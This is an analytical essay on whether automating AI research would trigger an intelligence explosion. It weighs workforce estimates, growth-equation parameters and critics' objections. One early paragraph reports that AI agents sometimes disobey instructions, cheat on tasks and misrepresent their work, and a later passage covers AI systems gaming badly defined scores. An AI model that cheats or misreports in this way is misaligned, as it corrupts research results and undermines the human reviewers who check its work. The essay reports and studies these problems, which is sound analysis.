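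Chan and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. Cheating is especially harmful in research because a false result can send later experiments in the wrong direction, and somebody has to check the work to catch it. In METR's evaluations, the agents' runs should in theory take about a day, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspicious runs and fix broken tasks.

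None of this refutes the first premise, because Chan and colleagues say only that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research. But the systems fail mostly at judging what is worth doing and whether it has been done well, and full automation would require those abilities too.

### The dispute over checkable results

Whether AI systems will soon acquire that judgement depends largely on how well reinforcement learning works for tasks that software cannot easily check. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress in AI capabilities had sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

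Chan and colleagues think AI research belongs with programming and mathematics because it is mainly digital work with many clear measures of success. They add that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate it and unmatched data on how their own staff do it. They therefore expect that AI research may be automated before most other work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in November 2026 and defended it later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Patel accepted that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, including editing Patel's videos. But AI systems are reaching or passing human level where progress is easy to verify, and Patel thinks AI research has many measures that can stand in for general progress. The clearest is used in pre-training, where developers hold back some text and measure how well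 the model predicts it. A change to the data or the algorithm that lowers the prediction error is an improvement, and a computer can check this without human judgment.

Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the difficult step of defining a score that captures what people want and cannot be gamed, which has to happen before an AI system can improve it. Gaming a score is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Wu argued that turning vague concepts into something measurable is most of the work of building general AI, and that it depends on good data and training environments. If AI systems learn to exploit a badly defined score, developers have to make costly fixes later.

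Patel replied that good measures of general ability exist that don't depend on how an AI is built. Researchers could test how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it could work out general relativity after training only on text from before 1700. Patel also argued that improvements to learning methods tend to apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also works for generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming problems and are now useful in many other fields. A real advance should therefore show up on many measures, which makes it harder to mistake a trick for progress.

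Patel described a study done with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the progress in pre-training. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. Patel argued that machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in the subjects the data covers, so an AI system that could do machine-learning research could do it too.

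Patel's reply is convincing about pre-training, where researchers have relied on the measure for years, but it is weaker elsewhere. A score for predicting text does not measure whether a model follows instructions honestly or can manage a long project. Some of Patel's other measures are slow and expensive. Testing a system on pre-1700 knowledge, for example, means training a model from scratch on old text. METR's result also supports Wu, who said that designing a useful evaluation was hard. The models METR tested could not do this to the satisfaction of METR's researchers.

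That leaves a plausible middle position, in which AI systems take over the parts of research that have good measures while people continue to write the measures. OpenAI's current figures fit this description, since agents do well at monitoring but do very little planning. How much this division of labour would speed up progress depends on how much the remaining human work delays everything else.

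### Forecasts of full automation

Experts who have seen much of the same evidence still disagree by more than a decade about when AI research will be fully automated. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, it has already met that goal. OpenAI also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is a target rather than a forecast, and meeting it need not amount to full automation, because OpenAI intends the automated researcher to work under human supervision.

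Patel expects superintelligence, a level of ability well beyond full automation, by 2030. This forecast assumes that AI systems skilled at machine-learning research will soon make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but still saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

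Field and colleagues found similar disagreement in 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Participants broadly expected AI agents to develop from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see more of the newest systems but also have a stronger motive to believe in them.

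Recent forecasts give some reason to expect AI to improve faster than predicted, at least on tasks that are easy to check. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative, and by November METR had measured a horizon of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. There is no comparable record for forecasts of research judgement, because METR has only just begun to test it.

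## How the feedback loop would work

Chan and colleagues' second premise is that automation would enlarge the research workforce, which would then build AI systems that enlarge it further. To show why numbers matter, they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

Other technologies have feedback loops too. For example, engineers use better chips to run better chip-design software, but people still do much of the work on the next chip. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI systems would do a growing share of it, so each software advance would speed up more of the process that produces the next one.

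### The size of the workforce

Chan and colleagues measure the workforce by the number of human researchers whose output the available AI systems could match, and they call this number E. To estimate it, they divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number of tokens that a day of research takes:

10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

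In words, ten trillion tokens divided by half a million gives 20 million researchers.

The ten trillion figure is for OpenAI alone, and the method comes from a 2025 calculation by Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first estimate was based on hardware. Epoch used press reports to estimate that the chips OpenAI uses for running models were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Together, these can do roughly 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion calculations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about four billion messages a day. If each averaged four thousand tokens, and other software built on OpenAI's models added a quarter as many again, the total was about 20 trillion tokens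 a day. Chan and colleagues use a round figure at the bottom of the hardware range.

The figure of half a million tokens per day of research comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also attempted. AI models wrote about that many tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Because this number is so uncertain, Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The workforce would be two million if a day of research takes five million tokens, or 200 million if it takes 50,000.

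Epoch's own estimate was lower. It counted human thought as tokens, at 380 words a minute, which gives about 240,000 tokens in a working day and a workforce of 80 million. It also counted the tokens that GPT-5 needs for software tasks of known length, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch combined the two methods to get a median of seven million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's compute by a guess at the computing power of the human brain, gives about 100,000.

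Even 100,000 is about ten times the total staff of all the leading AI companies, which Epoch put at around 10,000, and not all of those people are researchers. However, the estimates assume that the research workforce would get all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve ChatGPT's users. A company that wanted to keep its customers could use only some of those chips for research. A tenth of them would support two million researchers on Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

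### Whether expert-level systems would cost more to run

The estimate depends on expert-level systems costing about as much to run as today's, but there are several reasons to think the first ones would cost more.

RE-Bench's figure of half a million tokens covers what the models wrote in up to eight hours, whether or not their work was as good as an expert's. On this benchmark, agents did better than people when both had little time, but people did better when both had a lot. A system that could match an expert's full day of work might have needed many more tokens.

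Eth and Davidson raised a more extreme possibility in their Forethought report. The first systems to match experts at everything might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people.

AI use by OpenAI's own researchers offers a rough check. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. There were 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, which puts a day of agent work at $300 or more. By contrast, half a million tokens cost $5 at the GPT-5 price Epoch used, $10 per million tokens.

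This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's figures may include the cost of text that agents read as well as text they write, prices vary between models, and an agent may do several days of human work in eight hours. But if the cost were in fact sixty times higher, the 20 million researchers would shrink to about 330,000.

Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasts based on what agents can do often leave out cost. METR (2026) measured cost directly in July, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents on a record from March, in which training took about 86 seconds.

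The agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Those based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, and on a small budget they were better value than people. But their progress slowed, and people became better value once the budget reached a few thousand dollars, if not sooner. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that paying for a second agent adds little once those have been found.

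If that is right, the number of human researchers that such agents could replace depends on the task. One agent can do the work of several people on some tasks, but no number of agents would be enough on others. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the systems have already reached expert level. That is legitimate, but it means that the figure of 20 million researchers applies only once systems reach that level. METR also found that experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although it thinks that its setup was wasteful. Tokens may therefore be a fairly small part of the cost of automated research.

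Still, the estimate leaves a lot of room for error. Even if running costs were a hundred times higher than Chan and colleagues assume, a single company could run 200,000 automated expert researchers. The automated workforce would be larger than the human one unless costs were more than a thousand times higher than assumed.

### How efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce

Chan and colleagues write that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would let a company run a hundred times as many AI researchers "over months or years". The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

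They base this on a finding by Cottier and colleagues that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The workforce would grow a hundredfold in about eight months at the fastest of these rates and in a little over two years at the slowest.

Part of the fall in prices came from better hardware, which would not help a company limited to its existing chips. If software alone doubled the efficiency of running models every 4.5 months, as it does for training, a hundredfold increase would take about two and a half years.

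If the first expert-level systems cost a thousand times as much to run as Chan and colleagues assume, the cost would fall to the assumed level in one to three years at the rates Cottier and colleagues found. High running costs would therefore delay the huge workforce rather than rule it out, provided that efficiency kept improving at about the present rate.

But it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

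### A loop with one researcher

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report illustrates the problem with an example. A company has enough chips to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The ideas in two papers double the researcher's efficiency, so after two months the company can run two AI researchers on the same chips.

Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers can write in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, while the number of researchers doubles, then each doubling takes only 75% as long as the last, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

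If the number of papers needed instead triples each time, from two to six to 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress slows down because the difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The tipping point between these cases is where the number of papers exactly doubles each time, so that every doubling takes two months.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that does the same thing with continuous quantities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord traces it to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain technological progress in the whole economy:

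dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- A is software quality, a single number for how good AI software is.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- E is the effective research workforce.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they fall short of that, because they duplicate one another's work and have to spend time coordinating.
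- β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is zero, a fixed team can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage.

The percentage matters most, since steady progress in AI has meant steady doublings. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of progress as a fraction of the quality already reached:

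growth rate = A^(−β) × E^λ

With a fixed team of people, E stays the same, so if β is positive, the growth rate falls as software improves. To keep the growth rate steady through one doubling of A, the team must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). Jones argued that the economy had kept its growth steady in this way because better technology supported a larger population, which included more people with ideas.

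Under full automation, the population of researchers consists of AI systems, and it can grow much faster. Chan and colleagues assume that E is proportional to A, so that E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. The growth rate falls if λ is smaller and stays the same if the two are equal. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1.

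The tipping point is the same as in the example with papers. Each time A doubles, the company gets twice as many researchers, and it needs 2^(1/r) times as many to maintain its pace. When r is 1.39, the value in Chan and colleagues' calculation, it needs only 1.65 times as many, so it speeds up. When r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as many, so it slows down.

### Cheaper systems and abler systems

Every step after the substitution depends on E being proportional to A. Chan and colleagues give two justifications for this, one for each kind of progress A can stand for.

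If A measures inference efficiency, software progress lets existing systems run on less compute. Doubling A lets the company run twice as many copies on the same chips, so E is exactly proportional to A. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly progress of this kind.

If A measures training efficiency, the company can use its progress to train more capable systems instead. Doubling A is then like doubling the training compute, and it produces a better researcher rather than a second one. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was closer to this case. For E to remain proportional to A, a system trained with twice the effective compute would have to be worth twice as many human researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable", and Ho and Whitfill, whose Epoch AI analysis is the source of the calculation's values for λ and β, note that there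 is very little data on it.

This assumption could be wrong in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case abler systems would enlarge the effective workforce by more than the assumption allows. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an old language model, would arguably achieve little. But ability might also rise more slowly than effective compute. If E grows as A^c, the growth rate depends on the exponent cλ − β, and progress accelerates only if c × r is above 1. With r at 1.39, c must be greater than 0.72, so progress would not accelerate if doubling training efficiency made the workforce less than 1.65 times as effective.

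The justification is therefore strongest for cheaper systems, while companies tend to be more interested in capability. Ord says a model of cheaper systems describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. Ord suggests treating the model as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could work on making their successors more intelligent if that were more effective.

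The calculation mixes training and inference efficiency. It uses training efficiency for the current speed of progress and for λ and β, but E is exactly proportional to A only for inference efficiency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether research into the two kinds of efficiency has similar returns.

### From 4.5 months to five weeks

To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before (1/1.31).

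For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and add up the rest:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The table shows each step.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace at the end (start = 1) |
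|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.8 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |

Once progress is ten times as fast as today, a year's worth takes a tenth of 52 weeks, or about five weeks.

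Most of the acceleration comes near the end. In the first year, software quality doubles nearly four times, compared with between two and three times at today's pace, which would be a noticeable speedup but not an intelligence explosion. The last five doublings take less than five months in the calculation, compared with almost two years at today's pace.

Adding up whole doublings slightly overestimates the time. If progress starts at today's pace and speeds up smoothly, it is already a little faster by the middle of the first doubling, so that doubling takes just under four months. The equation gives a tenfold pace after about 15 months instead of 17. This difference is small compared with the effect of changing the inputs.

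### Changing the inputs

The calculation's λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made everyone else more productive. In Jones's theory λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call a value above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio between them is reasonably accurate.

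If only the ratio r is reliable, the calculation can show whether progress would accelerate (r above 1) but not how quickly, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but halves the difference, so progress takes almost twice as long to reach a tenfold pace.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until the pace is tenfold |
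|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | Never |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% | Never |

With λ at 1, the highest value in the standard theory, reaching a tenfold pace takes 23 months. With λ at 0.70, it takes 32 months. Chan and colleagues' figure of about a year and a half is therefore at the fast end of what their own value of r can support. The slower cases still end in an intelligence explosion, but governments would have about six to 15 months more warning.

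In the last row, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 5.2 and the third 5.9. Progress never stops, but nine doublings take more than six years, compared with less than three and a half at today's pace.

Each later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the first one takes, so a longer first doubling lengthens them all. If the first took six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025, the 17 months would become 23.

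### Infinity after 19 months

When each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, an endless series of doublings takes a finite time. The total approaches 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, when the formula gives infinite software quality. AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the same effect in 1985 with simpler numbers, as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years.

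Ord doubts that anyone working in this field expects infinite growth. An AI system takes some time to build its successor, and that time would have to shrink to zero for growth to become infinite. Ord compares the formula to exponential growth, which describes the spread of many things well until they run out of room. A formula can accurately describe a long stretch of progress and still be wrong about where it ends.

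In this example, however, the pace reaches ten times today's less than two months before the formula breaks down and gives infinity. By then software quality is doubling about every two weeks, much faster than companies can currently train a new model from scratch. So the early part of the table is more believable than the end, even to someone who accepts the values of λ and β.

### The missing jump

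Chan and colleagues also leave their estimate of the workforce out of their equation, and including it would make the projected progress faster. The calculation begins with full automation, when a company might suddenly have millions of researchers instead of thousands, but it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today.

The equation would give absurd results for a jump from 10,000 researchers to 20 million, a 2,000-fold increase. With λ at 1.40, progress would be about 42,000 times as fast, and software quality would double in less than five minutes. Even with λ at 0.70, progress would be about 200 times as fast, and quality would double in 16 hours. No company could run useful experiments that quickly. Economists developed the equation for research workforces that grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation sets no limit on how much research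 people can do in parallel. In a July report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Phil Trammell argued that progress might depend on how well millions of virtual researchers could divide up their work and combine the results.

Starting from today's pace avoids these absurd results, but it assumes that the new workforce makes no difference at first. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and some of the increase would come earlier, as AI systems took over one task after another. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated that software would double every month or two once AI systems could do all the research. If the first doubling took one month and the other inputs stayed the same, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about ten weeks.

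## Whether diminishing returns would stop the loop

Under full automation, each doubling of software quality would double the workforce of AI researchers. Progress would accelerate only if this extra labour outweighed the growing difficulty of the next doubling, which happens when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues' third premise is that r is probably high enough.

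### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results in several fields, including computing, farming and medicine, and found that steady progress in each took more and more research.

Computer chips are an example of diminishing returns to research. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of transistors that manufacturers could fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern engineers call Moore's law. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

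Yet r for chips was high, at about 5. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while research grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and r is the first number divided by the second. If better chips could have done the research themselves, and nothing else had got in the way, progress would have accelerated. Progress stayed steady because better chips did not supply more researchers, so companies had to keep hiring people.

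This figure can't be compared directly with estimates for AI. Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, while Chan and colleagues need an r for labour alone, which is lower. But ideas can get much harder to find without r falling below 1.

For the American economy as a whole, however, r must be well below 1, because the number of researchers grew about a hundredfold in seven decades while productivity grew by far less. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that productivity is growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s even though research has expanded. Many economists think discoveries have become harder as knowledge has accumulated, while the White House's science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities. If badly run institutions are part of the cause, ideas run out more slowly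 than the economy's history suggests.

Rates of improvement vary just as widely among algorithms. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report describes an analysis of many classes of algorithm, not only those in AI, over several decades. On very large datasets, close to half of the classes barely improved, about a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about another quarter doubled in less than a year. Language models are in the fastest group, since their training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Evidence from other fields therefore isn't enough to determine r for AI research.

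### How Ho and Whitfill estimated r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of research input and software quality. If input doubled twice while software quality doubled three times, r would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill made this comparison for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models.

They measured research input by counting published papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work. For language models, for example, they used papers that the catalogue labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. They counted papers rather than people because some researchers produce more than others. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill's appendix refers to papers.)

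They measured software quality by training efficiency. If 2025 models need a third of the compute that 2024 models needed for the same performance, software quality has tripled. They had only an average growth rate for each subfield, so they assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine a broad initial guess with the data to give a range of plausible values. Computer chess has much better data, because the ratings of chess programs show how progress varied over time.

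Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The table shows what the 90% intervals imply. Its last two columns give the factor by which a company's workforce would have to grow to keep the pace of progress steady while software quality doubles. If that factor is below two, progress accelerates under full automation.

| 90% interval for r | Growth needed at the low end | Growth needed at the high end |
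|---|---|---|
| 0.727 to 2.094 | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.380 to 2.708 | 6.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.069 to 3.212 (language models) | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The interval for language models, the most relevant subfield today, lies entirely above 1, but only just.

The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for possible errors in the measures or the equation. Ho and Whitfill used the same kind of data in all three subfields, so a flaw in counting papers could shift all three estimates in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate methods would be.

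### The effect of growing compute

Companies' compute grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger training runs, or have been possible only because of them. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates of r too high for a period when compute is fixed.

They cite an example from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of compute but relatively small gains in runs that use little. If companies had never scaled up their training runs, the transformer would have mattered much less.

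Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that includes compute directly, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025:

r = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

The top of the fraction is the growth of software quality, and the bottom is the growth of research input, which combines compute and staff. The values are continuous annual growth rates, except for ε:

- g_A, for software efficiency, is 1.1, or about a threefold rise each year.
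- g_K, for OpenAI's spending on compute, is 1.3, or nearly fourfold.
- g_L, for OpenAI's staff, is 0.85, or a little more than twofold.
- ε, the weight on compute, is 0.67.

The weight comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. That makes compute 59% of the total. A fuller accounting gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill took the average. With these values the formula gives an r of about 0.96, just below the tipping point.

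They suspect that this method makes r too low, because OpenAI also draws on ideas from academia, where researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. The uncorrected estimate is 0.96, so a small correction would take it past 1.

A much larger correction is needed if compute stops growing. In the simplest version of Ho and Whitfill's model, labour has a weight of only one third, so doubling the number of researchers on fixed compute raises research input by 26% instead of 100%. This cuts r to a third of its previous value, which lowers the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, all below 1.

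Chan and colleagues use the estimates without this cut, although they say they want r for labour alone. They treat compute as a separate obstacle and forecast a tenfold pace on the condition that no other bottleneck emerges. The forecast depends heavily on that condition, because on these figures progress could still slow once compute was fixed, even if they are right about diminishing returns.

The cut depends on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments, which nobody has measured well. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) made a smaller adjustment for compute and also allowed for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Its range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and it estimated about a 60% chance that software progress would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

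### Other errors in the estimates

Most estimates of r cover only pre-training, which probably makes them too low. They exclude gains from refining a finished model or giving it better tools, which can be large. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report cites an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved efficiency more than fivefold in a particular domain, and occasionally about a hundredfold. However, an estimate that included these gains would also have to include the research effort that produced them, so r would rise only if post-training research has had higher returns than pre-training research.

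Counting papers could bias r in either direction. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the relevant work. A count of all AI papers would include many that contributed nothing to language models. The choice of which papers to count affects r only if the excluded fields grew at a different rate. Suppose software quality doubled six times while the number of language papers doubled four times, giving an r of 1.5. If the number of papers across all the fields that contributed doubled only three times, the true value would be 2. If it doubled six times, the true value would be 1.

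Using training efficiency in place of inference efficiency could also raise or lower the estimate. Assuming steady progress could do the same, because progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which a constant rate would hide. Ho and Whitfill add that r might be lower if it were based on intelligence itself, which has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further statistical analysis of the same data would not help much, and they called for experiments. For example, an experiment could assign researchers compute budgets at random to measure how much the budget affects what they discover. Ho and Whitfill also proposed finding out how much software progress comes from better data, because an intelligence explosion might be less likely if much of it does. Patel and Han partly addressed this question in a study of pre-training, which found that data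 mattered more than network design. That finding is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion if AI systems can improve the data too.

### How long r would have to stay above 1

Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will reach computational and physical limits. Their forecast of a tenfold pace depends on r staying near its current estimated value while software quality doubles about eight and a half times, a 360-fold improvement.

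At today's pace, companies would make that much progress in a little over three years. Language models went through about 16 doublings between 2012 and 2023, so another eight or nine would not be unusual in themselves. But it would be unusual to make them with nearly fixed compute and a workforce growing far faster than any in the historical data.

If r held for only four doublings and then dropped below 1, the pace would peak at about three times today's before declining. This would be a borderline case under Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

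### Ten times fewer researchers, or ten times more

Adding researchers has its own diminishing returns, because they may duplicate one another's work or be unable to divide an important problem between them. The growth equation represents this with λ, which lowers the benefit of every doubling of the workforce by the same proportion, so an unlimited workforce would still produce unlimited progress.

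Ho and Whitfill find that implausible because experiments take time and some innovations have to come one after another. They write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, citing Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026).

Trammell has proposed a different kind of equation, in which the benefit of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is. A simplified example shows the effect. Set software quality A and the research workforce R to 1 today, and let

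speed of progress = 2 / (1/A + 1/R)

As R grows, 1/R shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches 2A. More researchers then add almost no speed until the software improves. The ceiling of twice today's speed is only an illustration, and the real one could be much higher or lower. The table compares this formula with the growth equation, using a λ of 0.7.

| Research workforce (today = 1) | Speed in the growth equation | Speed with a ceiling |
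|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 2.0 |

In Chan and colleagues' thought experiment, progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. Both formulas in the table give that result, with slowdowns of almost the same size, but they give different results for ten times as many researchers. One can therefore accept the thought experiment and still expect a much larger workforce to achieve little. The asymmetry arises because a company with few researchers gives them its most promising projects, so extra researchers get less promising ones.

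A ceiling on the speed of AI progress would not necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. If the ceiling were 20 times today's speed rather than twice, a company could make years of progress in months without reaching it. Ho and Whitfill note that equations of this type are harder to estimate, and nobody yet knows where the ceiling is.

The thought experiment works better for speed than for numbers. Chan and colleagues also imagine researchers who are ten times slower. In the reverse case, a researcher who thinks ten times faster could finish a series of dependent steps in a tenth of the time, apart from waiting for experiments. Ten ordinary researchers could not match this, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes an essay in which Patel says today's AI systems work about ten times as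 fast as people.

### Agent swarms

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reviews experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel, and argues that extra agents help to solve many problems faster but do much less to solve harder ones. In these experiments, the gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly and may have stopped altogether. They were far below the gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, both at 100 agents and when Naam extrapolated the results to a billion.

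One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Since 124-fold is about seven doublings, each doubling of token use came with about 7% more experiments.

The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, however, because it depends on how many chips are free to run them, and agents may use extra tokens to design better experiments or analyse results more carefully. The figure also describes today's agents, which still need frequent help, while Chan and colleagues' argument concerns systems at expert level.

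Extending a curve from 100 agents to a billion is also at least as risky as applying the growth equation to millions of researchers. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than anyone would like. In an introduction to the post, Noah Smith mentions as a possible counterexample that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, to a large swarm of agents. One success doesn't show whether a smaller swarm would have failed, but it makes it harder to believe that swarms are useful only for easy work.

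More importantly, AI research consists of many problems that agents can work on separately, such as filtering data sources, testing training methods and fixing faults. Even if swarms mainly let a company do more of this work at once, they could speed up progress considerably until the company ran out of separate projects worth doing. After that, the limit Naam describes would matter.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

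*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published the day before Chan and colleagues' paper, makes the most specific case against the third premise. Naam finds that, on current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that even fully automating the research would not guarantee an explosion, because the diminishing returns would remain. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology.

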